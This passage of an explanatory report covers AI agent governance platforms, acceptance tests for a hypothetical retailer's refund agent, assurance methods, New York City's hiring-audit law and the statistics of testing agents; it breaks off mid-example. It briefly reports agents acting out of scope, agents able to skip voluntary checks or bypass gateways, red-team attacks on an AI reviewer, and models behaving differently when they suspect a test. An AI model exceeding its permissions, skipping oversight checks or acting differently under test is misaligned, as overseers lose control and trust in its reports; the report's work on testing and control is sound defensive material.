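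Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. In that survey, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and the same share wanted faster approval. The article doesn't name a sponsor, but it quotes the chief executive of the consultancy Avanade, which may have commissioned the survey. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for the security vendor Cequence. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the companies, and 29% reported a measurable impact. These surveys are decent evidence that large companies have a problem, but neither measured whether a platform solves it.

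### Controlled studies

There is better evidence for particular checks than for whole platforms. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested language models with simulated tools in three modes: without governance, with governance rules that only recorded violations, and with rules that blocked them. In the recording mode, the model received the same prompts and tool responses as in the ungoverned mode, so the researchers could count the violations it attempted without influencing its behavior.

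The design uses the same rules to block actions and to count violations, a weakness that buyers should avoid copying. If the rules leave out a harmful action, the platform lets it through and its score doesn't drop.

Results from other tests conflict. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* measured its own checks on customer-service agents and found no significant effect, but the fixed checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* helped agents complete more tasks. Checks can increase task completion only if the agent would otherwise make mistakes that cause a task to fail, which may explain some of the disagreement.

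Evidence from hospital software comes closer to a before-and-after study. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes the governance of an agent that clinicians use inside electronic health records (EHR). When monitoring found a problem, engineers changed the system and measured the effect in a controlled experiment. These experiments tested individual repairs, and the paper notes that such practical work is still rare in clinical AI. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) similarly notes a lack of experiments on whether adopting a written governance specification makes a capable coding agent behave better.

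None of these studies compares companies before and after they bought a commercial platform. The hypothetical retailer could run its own small experiment with a low-stakes rule, such as "read the returns policy before refunding less than 20 euros". It could enforce the rule on a random half of the tickets and only log violations on the other half. After a month, it could compare the two halves to see how many wrong refunds enforcing the rule prevented and how many tickets it left unfinished.

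### Frontier's comparison of 23 offers

Frontier's November 2026 buyer's guide assesses 23 offers. It distinguishes "enterprise reach", the ability to list a company's AI systems, from "enforceable authority", the ability to control them. A vendor whose product has only enterprise reach can truthfully advertise that it covers every agent in the company.

Frontier based its assessments on public documents available on 9 November and didn't test the products. It distinguishes documented controls from mere claims, launches and previews, and treats missing documentation as an open question, not as proof that a feature is missing. But a vendor's manual describes what the product should do. A well-documented control can still fail under load, or half of the agents can bypass it. Frontier doesn't rank the products or present its guide as a certification. The retailer can use its comparison to draw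 up a shortlist and a list of questions, but then has to answer those questions by testing the products.

### Seven acceptance tests

An acceptance test is a trial that a product must pass before the buyer relies on it. The hypothetical retailer can run one in a copy of its systems, with test customers and no real money. The compliance officer should write down what counts as a pass beforehand, because excusing a failure is tempting after months of negotiation.

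1. Plant forbidden actions. Testers send the gateway 200 calls that break a known rule, such as a 350-euro refund without approval, two payments of 175 euros on one order, or an email to one customer after the agent has opened another's account.
2. Try legitimate actions. The retailer replays 3,000 past calls that staff have confirmed were correct. If the gateway blocks none, the retailer can be 95% confident that it would block fewer than one legitimate call in 1,000, or 50 a day.
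3. Switch the platform off. Testers stop the rule-checking software, then separately cut its connection to the approval system. Refunds should stop both times, while the agent can still read the returns policy. When service returns, no customer should receive a refund twice.
4. Revoke an agent. Testers withdraw the agent's access halfway through a task and count the calls that still succeed. Other agents should keep working.
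5. Change the model. An engineer replaces the agent's model without telling the compliance officer. The platform should block the release or raise an alert, and the testers should then repeat the first two tests, because another model may phrase its calls differently.
6. Export the records. Staff export a week of records without the vendor's help, in a format that other software can read, and compare them with the payment system's own list of refunds.
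7. Ask an outsider to reconstruct a decision. Someone who has never used the platform receives the exported records for five decisions. For each one, they have to work out what the agent wanted to do, which rule applied, what facts it used and who approved the action.

The first test works better if the retailer sends calls straight to the gateway instead of asking the agent to misbehave. A well-trained model may refuse to request a forbidden refund, which would leave the gateway untested. Afterwards, the retailer can test the agent and gateway together, starting in log-only mode, to learn how often the model attempts a violation.

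The vendor shouldn't write the forbidden calls or receive them in advance. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* reports that researchers tend to introduce each enforcement system with its own benchmark. A vendor's demonstration has the same weakness, since the system's maker also chooses the test. The retailer should also keep some of the 200 calls secret so that it can retest the platform with them after the vendor's next update.

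Companies have some reason to doubt that they would pass these tests. In EY's December survey, only 65% of respondents said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds* reports that 78% of nearly 1,000 US business leaders lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. Grant Thornton is an accounting firm, so it too has an interest in the answer. The fourth and seventh tests would replace these opinions with a measured delay and a list of questions the company couldn't answer from its records.

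Agents bought from a vendor are harder to test. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* says that a third-party agent comes with claims about its behaviour but no evidence of how it produces that behaviour. The buyer may not be able to see the agent's plans, its actions or the path it took. The retailer can still plant forbidden requests where such an agent connects to the retailer's own payment and customer systems.

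### Why blocking 97% may mean stopping 82%

Suppose the platform blocks 194 of the 200 planted violations:

194 / 200 = 97%

This result applies only to actions that reach the enforcement point. If 85% of the retailer's agent traffic passes through the gateway and the other 15% reaches the payment and email systems some other way, the platform's overall coverage is:

0.97 × 0.85 = 82%

At the five violations a day assumed earlier, about 320 a year would get through, compared with 55 if all traffic used the gateway. Routing the remaining traffic through the gateway would raise the share of violations caught to 97%, while perfect detection at the gateway would raise it only to 85%. The retailer should therefore look for the 15% of traffic that bypasses the gateway before asking the vendor for better detection.

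The 82% estimate is also uncertain. With 200 test calls, the true blocking rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 94% to 99%, so the platform might stop roughly 80% to 84% of all violations. The larger uncertainty is whether violations are as common in the uncontrolled traffic as in the rest, as the estimate assumes. They may be more common there, since unregistered agents and improvised scripts are the most likely to bypass the gateway. If 40% of violations came through the uncontrolled 15% of traffic, the platform would stop only 58% of all violations (0.60 × 0.97).

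*guardscope* (2026) lists 15 paths that an action can take from a model's decision to its effect, and eight arrangements of controls that companies use in practice. For instance, an agent's software can start a tool as a local program, or the agent's code can open a network connection directly. A gateway in front of the software checks neither of these paths. The paper also presents a method that predicts from a control's source code which of the 15 paths the control can check.

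Coverage also depends on whether the agent can skip the check. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the rule-checking software, from enforced compliance, where every action must pass through it. Only enforced compliance gives guarantees that anyone can verify. An agent that usually calls the checker might pass all 200 planted tests and still skip the check later.

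The vendor can't supply the 85% figure, because its product has no record of actions that bypassed it. The retailer has to count the agents' calls in the systems that receive them, such as the payment system, email server and customer database, then divide the gateway's count by that total. If those systems can't distinguish agents from staff, the retailer should fix that before buying a platform.

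### One cloud provider or an independent layer

A company whose agents nearly all run with one cloud provider has good reason to start with that provider's tools. Those tools already use the company's logins and permissions, and they often control the provider's own agents in more detail than an outside product could. The company also avoids paying a second supplier and having to work out which one is responsible when something fails.

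A governance layer independent of the cloud providers suits a company with agents on several clouds or inside business software it has bought. Gartner advises buyers to look for a platform that works with their existing technology. But an independent product doesn't necessarily control agents that run elsewhere, and some may only list them. An extra layer can also fail or slow the agents down.

The retailer can decide by listing the agents that can move money, send data or change records, and noting where each runs. If 11 of 12 run on one cloud, the provider's tools plus a limit in the payment system may be enough. If six run elsewhere, the provider's gateway could leave half of the risky agents uncontrolled, and an independent product that passes the first test on all 12 would be worth its price.

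### A full suite or separate parts

A suite can give everyone the same definitions. Frontier argues that a company's different kinds of AI, from credit-scoring models to agents that buy supplies, need different tests but should have compatible definitions of an owner, an approval and an incident. With separate products, the refund agent might be listed as "support-agent" in the register and as a string of digits in the gateway, and someone would have to match the two by hand during an incident.

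Buying separate parts lets the retailer choose the best gateway and the best register, and replace one without losing the other. Even a suite may be a set of products that the vendor bought and put behind one screen. Frontier warns that "a common screen does not prove a common policy model", and advises companies to decide how their controls should fit together before they choose a console. The retailer can check a suite by changing the refund limit in its policy screen and seeing whether the gateway applies the new limit without anyone re-entering it.

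Gartner expects the market to consolidate, which could make small vendors financially safer but could also leave customers with products that no longer fit their needs. Start-ups may offer more targeted products, but there is a higher risk that a buyer will acquire the company and drop the product. In a market this young, buying separate parts on short contracts seems safer if the retailer has engineers to connect them. A company without them will probably get more from a suite, even a mediocre one. In both cases, the export test shows how hard it would be to leave.

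### When ordinary GRC software is enough

EY's US survey and the Vanson Bourne survey covered only large companies, so their results are poor evidence that a small company needs a special platform. A company with six AI tools, none of which can act without a person, can keep its register, risk assessments and approvals in ordinary GRC software or even a spreadsheet. It has few systems to find, and one person may know them all.

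Even a single agent doesn't necessarily change this. If the shop's agent handles 50 tickets a day and proposes ten refunds, an employee can approve the refunds one by one in about half an hour, and a cap in the payment system covers the remaining risk. Frontier warns that a platform that makes every legitimate action slow or expensive can destroy the value it should protect, and a small shop would reach that point quickly.

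GRC software is not enough when the agent pays refunds or sends customer data without a person checking each action. The shop then needs an enforcement point, but it may already have one in its payment provider's settings or its cloud account. A full platform is easier to justify when several agents share customer data or staff can no longer list from memory what each agent is allowed to do.

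## What standard assurance methods check and how they have performed

Acceptance tests give the retailer evidence about its own gateway, but its customers, regulators and insurers can't run those tests. They depend on assurance, which is the work of giving people other than the builder justified confidence that a system meets stated requirements. According to Deloitte's *The Role of Assurance in an Agentic Ecosystem*, generative and agentic AI still have no universally adopted assurance method. Companies therefore mostly use methods that predate today's agents.

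### What each method examines

| Method | What it examines | Who does it, and when | What a pass entitles someone to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Whom a system could harm, and how badly | Usually the organisation itself, before launch | We considered these harms and chose these safeguards |
| Documentation review | Records of a system's purpose, data, tests and limits | Colleagues, a buyer or an auditor, before approval or purchase | The records are complete and consistent |
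| Benchmark testing | Performance on a fixed set of tasks | The developer or a laboratory, usually before release | This version reached this score on these tasks |
| Red teaming | Whether skilled attackers can make the system misbehave | Staff or hired specialists, mostly before release | These attackers, with this much time and access, did not succeed |
| Bias audit | Outcomes for different groups of people | In New York City, an independent auditor, every year | In this data, the groups' results differed by this much |
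| Management-system certification | An organisation's policies, responsibilities and reviews | An outside certifier, every three years with yearly checks in between | The organisation manages its AI work as the standard requires |
| EU conformity assessment | Whether a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements | The provider or an outside body, before release and after substantial modifications | The provider declares that this system meets the requirements |

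Benchmark tests, red teaming and bias audits examine what a system does. The other methods rely mainly on interviews and documents, which may include test results.

Benchmarks measure how well an agent handles a fixed set of cases, while red teams look for ways to make it fail. Suppose the invented retailer's agent handles 480 of 500 old tickets correctly, a score of 96%. If none of those customers falsely claimed that a manager had approved a refund, the score gives no information about that trick. A red team would probably try it early. But if a red team fails to break the agent, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort it made, since three days of failed attacks are much weaker evidence than three months.

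### Why a certified company can have a faulty agent

Suppose the retailer applies for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. Its own procedure requires a test refund after every release. The certifier's auditor asks for the records of three releases and sees that the test was run after each one and the software refused the refund every time. The auditor also confirms that the agent has an owner and a risk assessment, and the retailer gets its certificate.

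All three tests used a single payment of 201 euros. Nobody tried two payments of 175 euros on one order, and the agent can still pay 350 euros that way. The auditor correctly found that the retailer follows its procedure, but the certificate is weak evidence about how this agent behaves.

The auditor may not have looked at the refund agent. Management-system audits rely on samples, and if the auditor picked 5 of the retailer's 70 known systems at random, the chance of including the agent would be 1 in 14.

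A certificate gives a buyer useful information about the organisation. When someone discovers a fault such as a double payment, a certified company should already have a person responsible for fixing it and a process for checking whether other systems have the same fault. These arrangements also apply to systems the company hasn't built yet, which a test of its current agent can't cover.

Buyers should still read suppliers' wording carefully. Genesys' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page from a maker of customer-service software, describes the certification as showing that the company applies the standard's controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". A reader could easily take this as a promise about the software. The certificate's scope statement shows which parts of the company the auditor examined, and a buyer should check that they include the team behind the product.

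Certifiers also need checking, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, explains that this new certification market needs specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff. Certifiers had no such published criteria for AI for about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, so a buyer may want to ask whether an organisation with an older certificate has since been audited again.

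### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

IEC (2025), ISO's partner organisation for electrical standards, describes certification under ISO/IEC 42001 as a "third-party conformity assessment activity". The EU AI Act also uses the term "conformity assessment", but for a different procedure that covers one high-risk system and often involves no third party.

For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, the provider assesses itself. If the retailer built its own recruitment screening, it would:

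1. check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements;
2. compare the technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems;
3. check that the design process and the plan for monitoring after release match the documentation;
4. sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE marking.

Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already require an outside assessment under their own laws, such as many medical devices. If the provider substantially modifies the system, it has to repeat the procedure.

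Authorities can check a self-assessment by demanding the documentation, and they can fine a provider whose system doesn't comply. But the CE marking on hiring software doesn't mean that an outsider has examined it. Nobody can measure how well the procedure works until the rules for listed uses take effect.

### Where these methods have helped

Canada has one of the longer records with impact assessments. Since April 2019, federal agencies have had to complete a scored questionnaire about their automated decision systems, and higher scores bring stricter requirements. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, counted 22 published assessments. Two officials who oversee the process said quality had improved, especially when agencies involved lawyers and subject experts as well as programmers. However, the officials were judging their own programme, and the agencies still assess themselves.

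Outsiders benefited more clearly. The immigration department published a supplement to its assessment of a tool that sorts work-permit applications. Immigration lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. Lawyers had previously asked for such documents with little success.

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes a documentation review at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Staff record each model's details on a "model card", which then goes through a technical review and a policy review. One interviewee called this record-keeping "incredibly helpful", and GCHQ has released the software for others to use. British police, who had less in-house expertise, paid for independent tests of live facial recognition. Those tests measured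 accuracy under particular operating conditions, so the results may not hold on a darker street or with a different camera.

Red teaming has led to repairs as well, such as Anthropic's fixes to Claude Code's AI reviewer after Apollo Research's synthetic attacks.

### New York City's law on hiring software

The best evidence on mandatory audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144. In July 2023, the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI, specifically software for hiring and promotion. An employer using this software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most-selected group, as the retailer's officer did to get 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.30 complies as long as it publishes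 the figure.

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether job seekers could find employers' audit reports and candidate notices. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Their searches and a follow-up survey found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The 95% of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such software, may have published the report where the students didn't look, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. An outsider can't tell which, and the paper calls this situation "null compliance".

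The law causes much of this uncertainty. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and CV 30% each, the software needs an audit. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the interview's to 40%, the same software no longer needs one. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

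Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while publishing a low ratio could help a rejected applicant win a much more expensive discrimination case. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study, described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8.

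The law did change some behaviour. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though nobody knows whether its applicants were better off with human screeners.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations. Few applicants could know they had something to complain about, and those who called often couldn't get through. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

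The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Both reviews were under the same law, so the difference came from poor execution. The department had an enforcement workbook and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither.

The Comptroller published these findings in December 2025, and the department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. DLA Piper and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* both tell employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Both firms sell compliance services to employers, so they benefit when employers expect stricter enforcement,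 even if the city doesn't follow through.

Illinois has since filled one of the gaps in New York's approach by prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions. The amendments, in force since January 2026, also require notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). New York City's own use of AI has drawn criticism similar to that of its enforcement. A separate state audit faulted the city for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026).

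### What the published audits found

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The audits therefore revealed possible discrimination, all of it in results broken down by race or by race and sex together.

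*Null Compliance* seems to contradict this, since only nine of its 386 ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. (The paper also gives 96% as the share of reports with ratios above the threshold, which doesn't match its own counts.) But both findings can be true. Its 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if 2.3% of ratios were low at random, about half of the reports would contain at least one:

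1 − 0.977^30 = 50%

A company can therefore truthfully advertise that nearly all its ratios were fine, while a critic truthfully reports that its audit found a problem.

Some of the audits were nearly worthless. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when they have too little real data, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Random scores give every group the same chance on average, so the ratios come out near 1 whatever the real software does. A better law would forbid this instead of relying on auditors to be careful.

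Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. Under the law's definition, no ratio can exceed 1, because each group is compared with the most-selected group. Yet 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors differed on which groups to consider. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

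The most serious problem with the rules may be that they let a software vendor pool data from many employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all of them, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants:

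52.5% / 58.3% = 0.90

This is comfortably above 0.8. But when the researchers analysed each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Results that favour a group in some jobs can hide results that harm it in others. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a separate calculation for each position, as the researchers recommend, although small employers may have too few applicants for a reliable result.

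### Limits that a better law would not remove

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose an audit covers 500 white applicants, of whom the software selects 250, and 100 Black applicants, of whom it selects 45. The ratio is 45% / 50% = 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black and the software rejected them all, the true ratio would be:

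(45 / 150) / 50% = 0.60

If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Both extremes are unlikely, but the published 0.90 doesn't show this range. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share was 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as the others. A law that requires employers to ask applicants about their race can hardly force the applicants to answer.

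Selection rates are also unreliable for small groups. If a group has only 12 applicants, selecting one more person raises its rate by about 8 percentage points. The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and *Null Compliance* found that the reports omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Publishing those ratios would add little reliable information.

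Even a flawless audit of one employer can't detect harm that builds up across employers. Bommasani and colleagues found that among people who applied to ten positions screened by pymetrics, the software rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would explain.

Finally, the ratio compares groups but doesn't measure whether the software chooses suitable people. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would do very well in a bias audit. To find out whether its tool works, an employer needs a different test, such as comparing the scores with how well people later did the job.

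### Unsuitable measures in official governance tools

Government tools for assessing AI have problems too. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), written for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, reviewed 18 tools from governments and international organisations, including guidance, questionnaires and software but no commercial governance platforms. Seven of the 18 (39%) mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised as unsuitable for the purpose.

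Two of the measures, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The third is the four-fifths rule, which US regulators wrote for employment decisions. Software such as AI Fairness 360 builds the rule's 80% threshold into general tests of bias, where it may have no legal or scientific basis. Kaye and Dixon call this "off-label" use, like prescribing a drug for an illness it was never approved to treat.

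The 39% figure makes the problem look worse than the evidence shows because it counts a brief mention the same as actual use. Chile's terms for buying AI only mention LIME as a possible method, while Singapore's AI Verify software runs SHAP. A document related to another of the seven, from Singapore's financial regulator, warns that such techniques may themselves introduce bias. The review didn't measure whether any tool had led to a wrong decision.

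The World Privacy Forum has since urged the US government to support a repeatable way of testing governance tools (*AI Governance Tools*). Until one exists, buyers have to question the tools' measures themselves. If a platform passed the retailer's refund agent because older customers got refunds at 85% of the rate of younger ones, above its 80% threshold, the compliance officer should ask why it uses that threshold. The 80% figure is a rule of thumb for hiring, but a fair refund rate depends on what customers bought and why they returned it.

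## Why standard assurance is not enough for autonomous agents

A better threshold would improve the retailer's fairness test, but the result would still describe one version of the agent on one set of tickets. Several groups of researchers argue that such a test is too little for a system that chooses its own actions. Their argument has five premises:

1. The same agent can act differently each time it gets the same task.
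2. Some violations lie in a sequence of actions, each of which is allowed.
3. Models, prompts and tools change after someone has approved the agent.
4. Agents affect one another, so tests of each one alone may miss what they do together.
5. Models may behave differently when they suspect a test.

The conclusion is that an assessment made once, before release, can't justify enough confidence in what the agent will do in operation.

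The argument also assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that confidence has to come from predicting the agent's behaviour. If a cap in the payment system limits the damage whatever the agent does, the retailer may not need that prediction. Much of the disagreement about the conclusion is about this assumption.

### Who makes the argument

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts from universities, industry and government, held in Valencia in March 2026. It calls for research into when certification can be done once and when an agent needs continuous assurance, which keeps gathering evidence while the agent is in use and starts again when the system changes. The workshop collected expert opinion and ran no experiments.

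*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating agents and compares agents with the software that ordinary testing methods suit best. Those methods assume, for example, that repeating a test gives the same result and that software found correct before release stays correct. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that most existing assurance was designed for short-lived systems that don't act on their own.

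The Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources paid the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to write *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). According to the report, conventional risk management requires a complete list of what a new system will do, which nobody can write for an agent with a broad task. Assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe, so many agents never get past the trial stage.

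These writers still want agents tested before release. Mirto and colleagues call established testing practice essential, and Jenkins and colleagues ask for more analysis before anyone approves an agent.

### How much agents vary between runs

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs with four models, ten for each model and question. The most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, and the least consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, used 4.2. Consistent behaviour was more often correct overall, but on the hardest questions the models were wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where they behaved consistently. An agent that gives the same answer every time a test is repeated may therefore be repeating the same mistake.

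In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents repeating a task usually called the same tools in the same order, with an average score of 0.87 out of 1, but the inputs they gave those tools were less similar, at 0.69. Agents with a highly consistent order of tools got 90.2% of results right, compared with 61.2% for the less consistent ones. Variation in the inputs had no measurable effect on correctness, but this is unlikely to hold for refunds. An agent that always looks up the customer's order and then issues a refund could pay 180 euros on one run and 280 on the next, breaking the invented retailer's limit on the second run.

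Stronger models seem to vary less between runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose the causes of faults, running each case three times. Agents using the weaker model, Luna, got 32% to 36% of cases right in some runs and wrong in others, compared with 7% to 8% for the stronger model, Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, so its main advantage was reliability. Results from older models may therefore exaggerate how inconsistent an agent built in late 2026 would be, but if even the 7% rate applied to 5,000 support tickets a day, it would affect 350 of them.

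Testers can account for variation by using a large enough sample, as researchers do in drug trials and opinion polls. The retailer needs to know how large that sample must be.

### How many clean test tasks are enough

Suppose the invented retailer runs *n* independent test tasks and finds no violation. If the true chance of a violation on each task is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

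(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The retailer handles 5,000 tasks a day, so the bound converts to violations as follows.

| Clean test tasks | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations the result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 a day |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 a day |
| 450,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 a month |

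These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be zero. But even 3,000 test tasks without a violation can't rule out five violations a day. If each violation sends a customer's data to a stranger, that could mean about 1,800 breaches a year.

The 15,000 tasks in the third row equal three days of real traffic. Software can quickly check them against a rule such as the refund limit. If a person has to judge each one, at three minutes per task, the work takes 750 hours.

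A good agent may also fail the test. An agent that commits one violation every ten days, far better than the target of one a day, would still have about a one-in-four chance of committing a violation in 15,000 tasks. One violation in the sample would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 a day, and the retailer would need roughly 23,700 tasks instead of 15,000 to bring the bound back down to one a day.

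The retailer must also repeat the test after each material change, because the clean result applies only to the old version. With one such change a week, it would run 780,000 test tasks a year, which is more than 40% of the number of real tasks. Few companies will do that, so most will either accept a weaker bound or stop retesting.

Success rates can mislead in a similar way. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks correctly has only about a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.95^10), assuming the tasks are independent. For the retailer, a 95% success rate would mean 250 failed tasks a day. A failed task isn't necessarily a violation, since the agent may only have given an unhelpful answer.

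### Why the test tasks may not count

The calculation assumes that each test task is a fresh, independent draw from the tasks the agent will meet in operation. Repeating the same ones doesn't satisfy this. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in an agent's average success rate:

variance = τ²/M + q/(M × N)

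M is the number of different tasks and N is the number of runs of each. The term τ² measures how much the chance of success differs from task to task, and q measures the randomness within a task. Running each task more times reduces only the part of the error that comes from q. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

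The difference can be much larger for rare violations. Suppose the hypothetical retailer reaches 15,000 test runs by running 500 old tickets 30 times each, and the agent goes wrong only on a kind of ticket that makes up one in 1,000, or about five a day in operation. There is a 61% chance (0.999^500) that the 500 tickets include none of that kind, in which case no number of repetitions will reveal the problem.

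Even 15,000 different test tickets don't help if they leave out the cases the agent gets wrong. Suppose they include no false claims of a manager's approval. If 1% of real tickets contain such a claim and the agent believes it 5% of the time, it will request an average of 2.5 improper refunds a day. It could still pass the test, however many tickets of the same kinds were added. Milletarì and Kundu make the general point that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

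Old tickets are more realistic than invented ones, but they have gaps too. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that real users rephrase their requests, add irrelevant details and correct themselves halfway through. Live systems also time out or return partial answers, which controlled benchmarks leave out. Fraudsters are the hardest to represent, because they look for whichever ticket works. The 3/n bound assumes that tickets arrive at random, so it doesn't apply when someone finds the one wording that tricks the agent and sends it 50 times.

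### Violations that lie in sequences

The earlier example of a data breach made up of two permitted steps showed that this premise is true, and it determines what a test has to cover. The invented retailer's agent has five tools and makes about ten calls per task. Even ignoring the inputs, that allows 5^10, or nearly ten million, sequences of calls. Most would never occur, but nobody can test them all.

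Testing each tool on its own would miss every violation of this kind. Mirto and colleagues therefore argue that trust in an agent has to come from checking whole execution paths in realistic conditions. Their argument supports a different kind of test, but it gives no reason why the retailer couldn't run that test before release. Testers can find these breaches by letting the agent handle full tickets and then checking which accounts it opened before each email. The number of paths also matters less for a fixed rule. The rule against sending an email after opening someone else's account covers all ten million orders, and testers can check it with a few dozen cases.

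Sequences therefore show that component tests aren't enough. They don't show that testing has to continue after release.

### Changes after approval

Assurance has to continue mainly because agents change. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 355 papers, found that changes to an agent's prompts, models or interfaces can affect behaviour that people had already accepted. Even a small change can be enough. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, mentioning a small fine made some models comply far less often.

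An update that improves a model on average can also make it worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after additional training on 507 business tasks in areas such as retail, insurance and banking support. The average success rate rose in all five areas, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. But performance improved on 291 individual tasks and fell on 126. Many of those 126 declines may be noise, since only 164 of the 417 changes were too large to attribute to chance. Still, a company that looked only at the averages would have no reason to check which customers the update had made worse off.

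Updates don't always reach every task at once either. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic updates its research agent, whose tasks can run for a long time. To avoid breaking tasks in progress, the company runs the old and new versions side by side and gradually moves traffic to the new one. During that period, a test result for one version applies to only some users.

Research has paid little attention to how long a test result stays valid. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 mainly concern how agents behave and only 14 concern validity over time. These counts measure the amount of research, not its quality, and a single reviewer selected the papers. But they suggest that a company will find little guidance on how long it can rely on a test.

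### Agents that affect one another

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose the numbers so that no software could meet both. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 costs $500 each:

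(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

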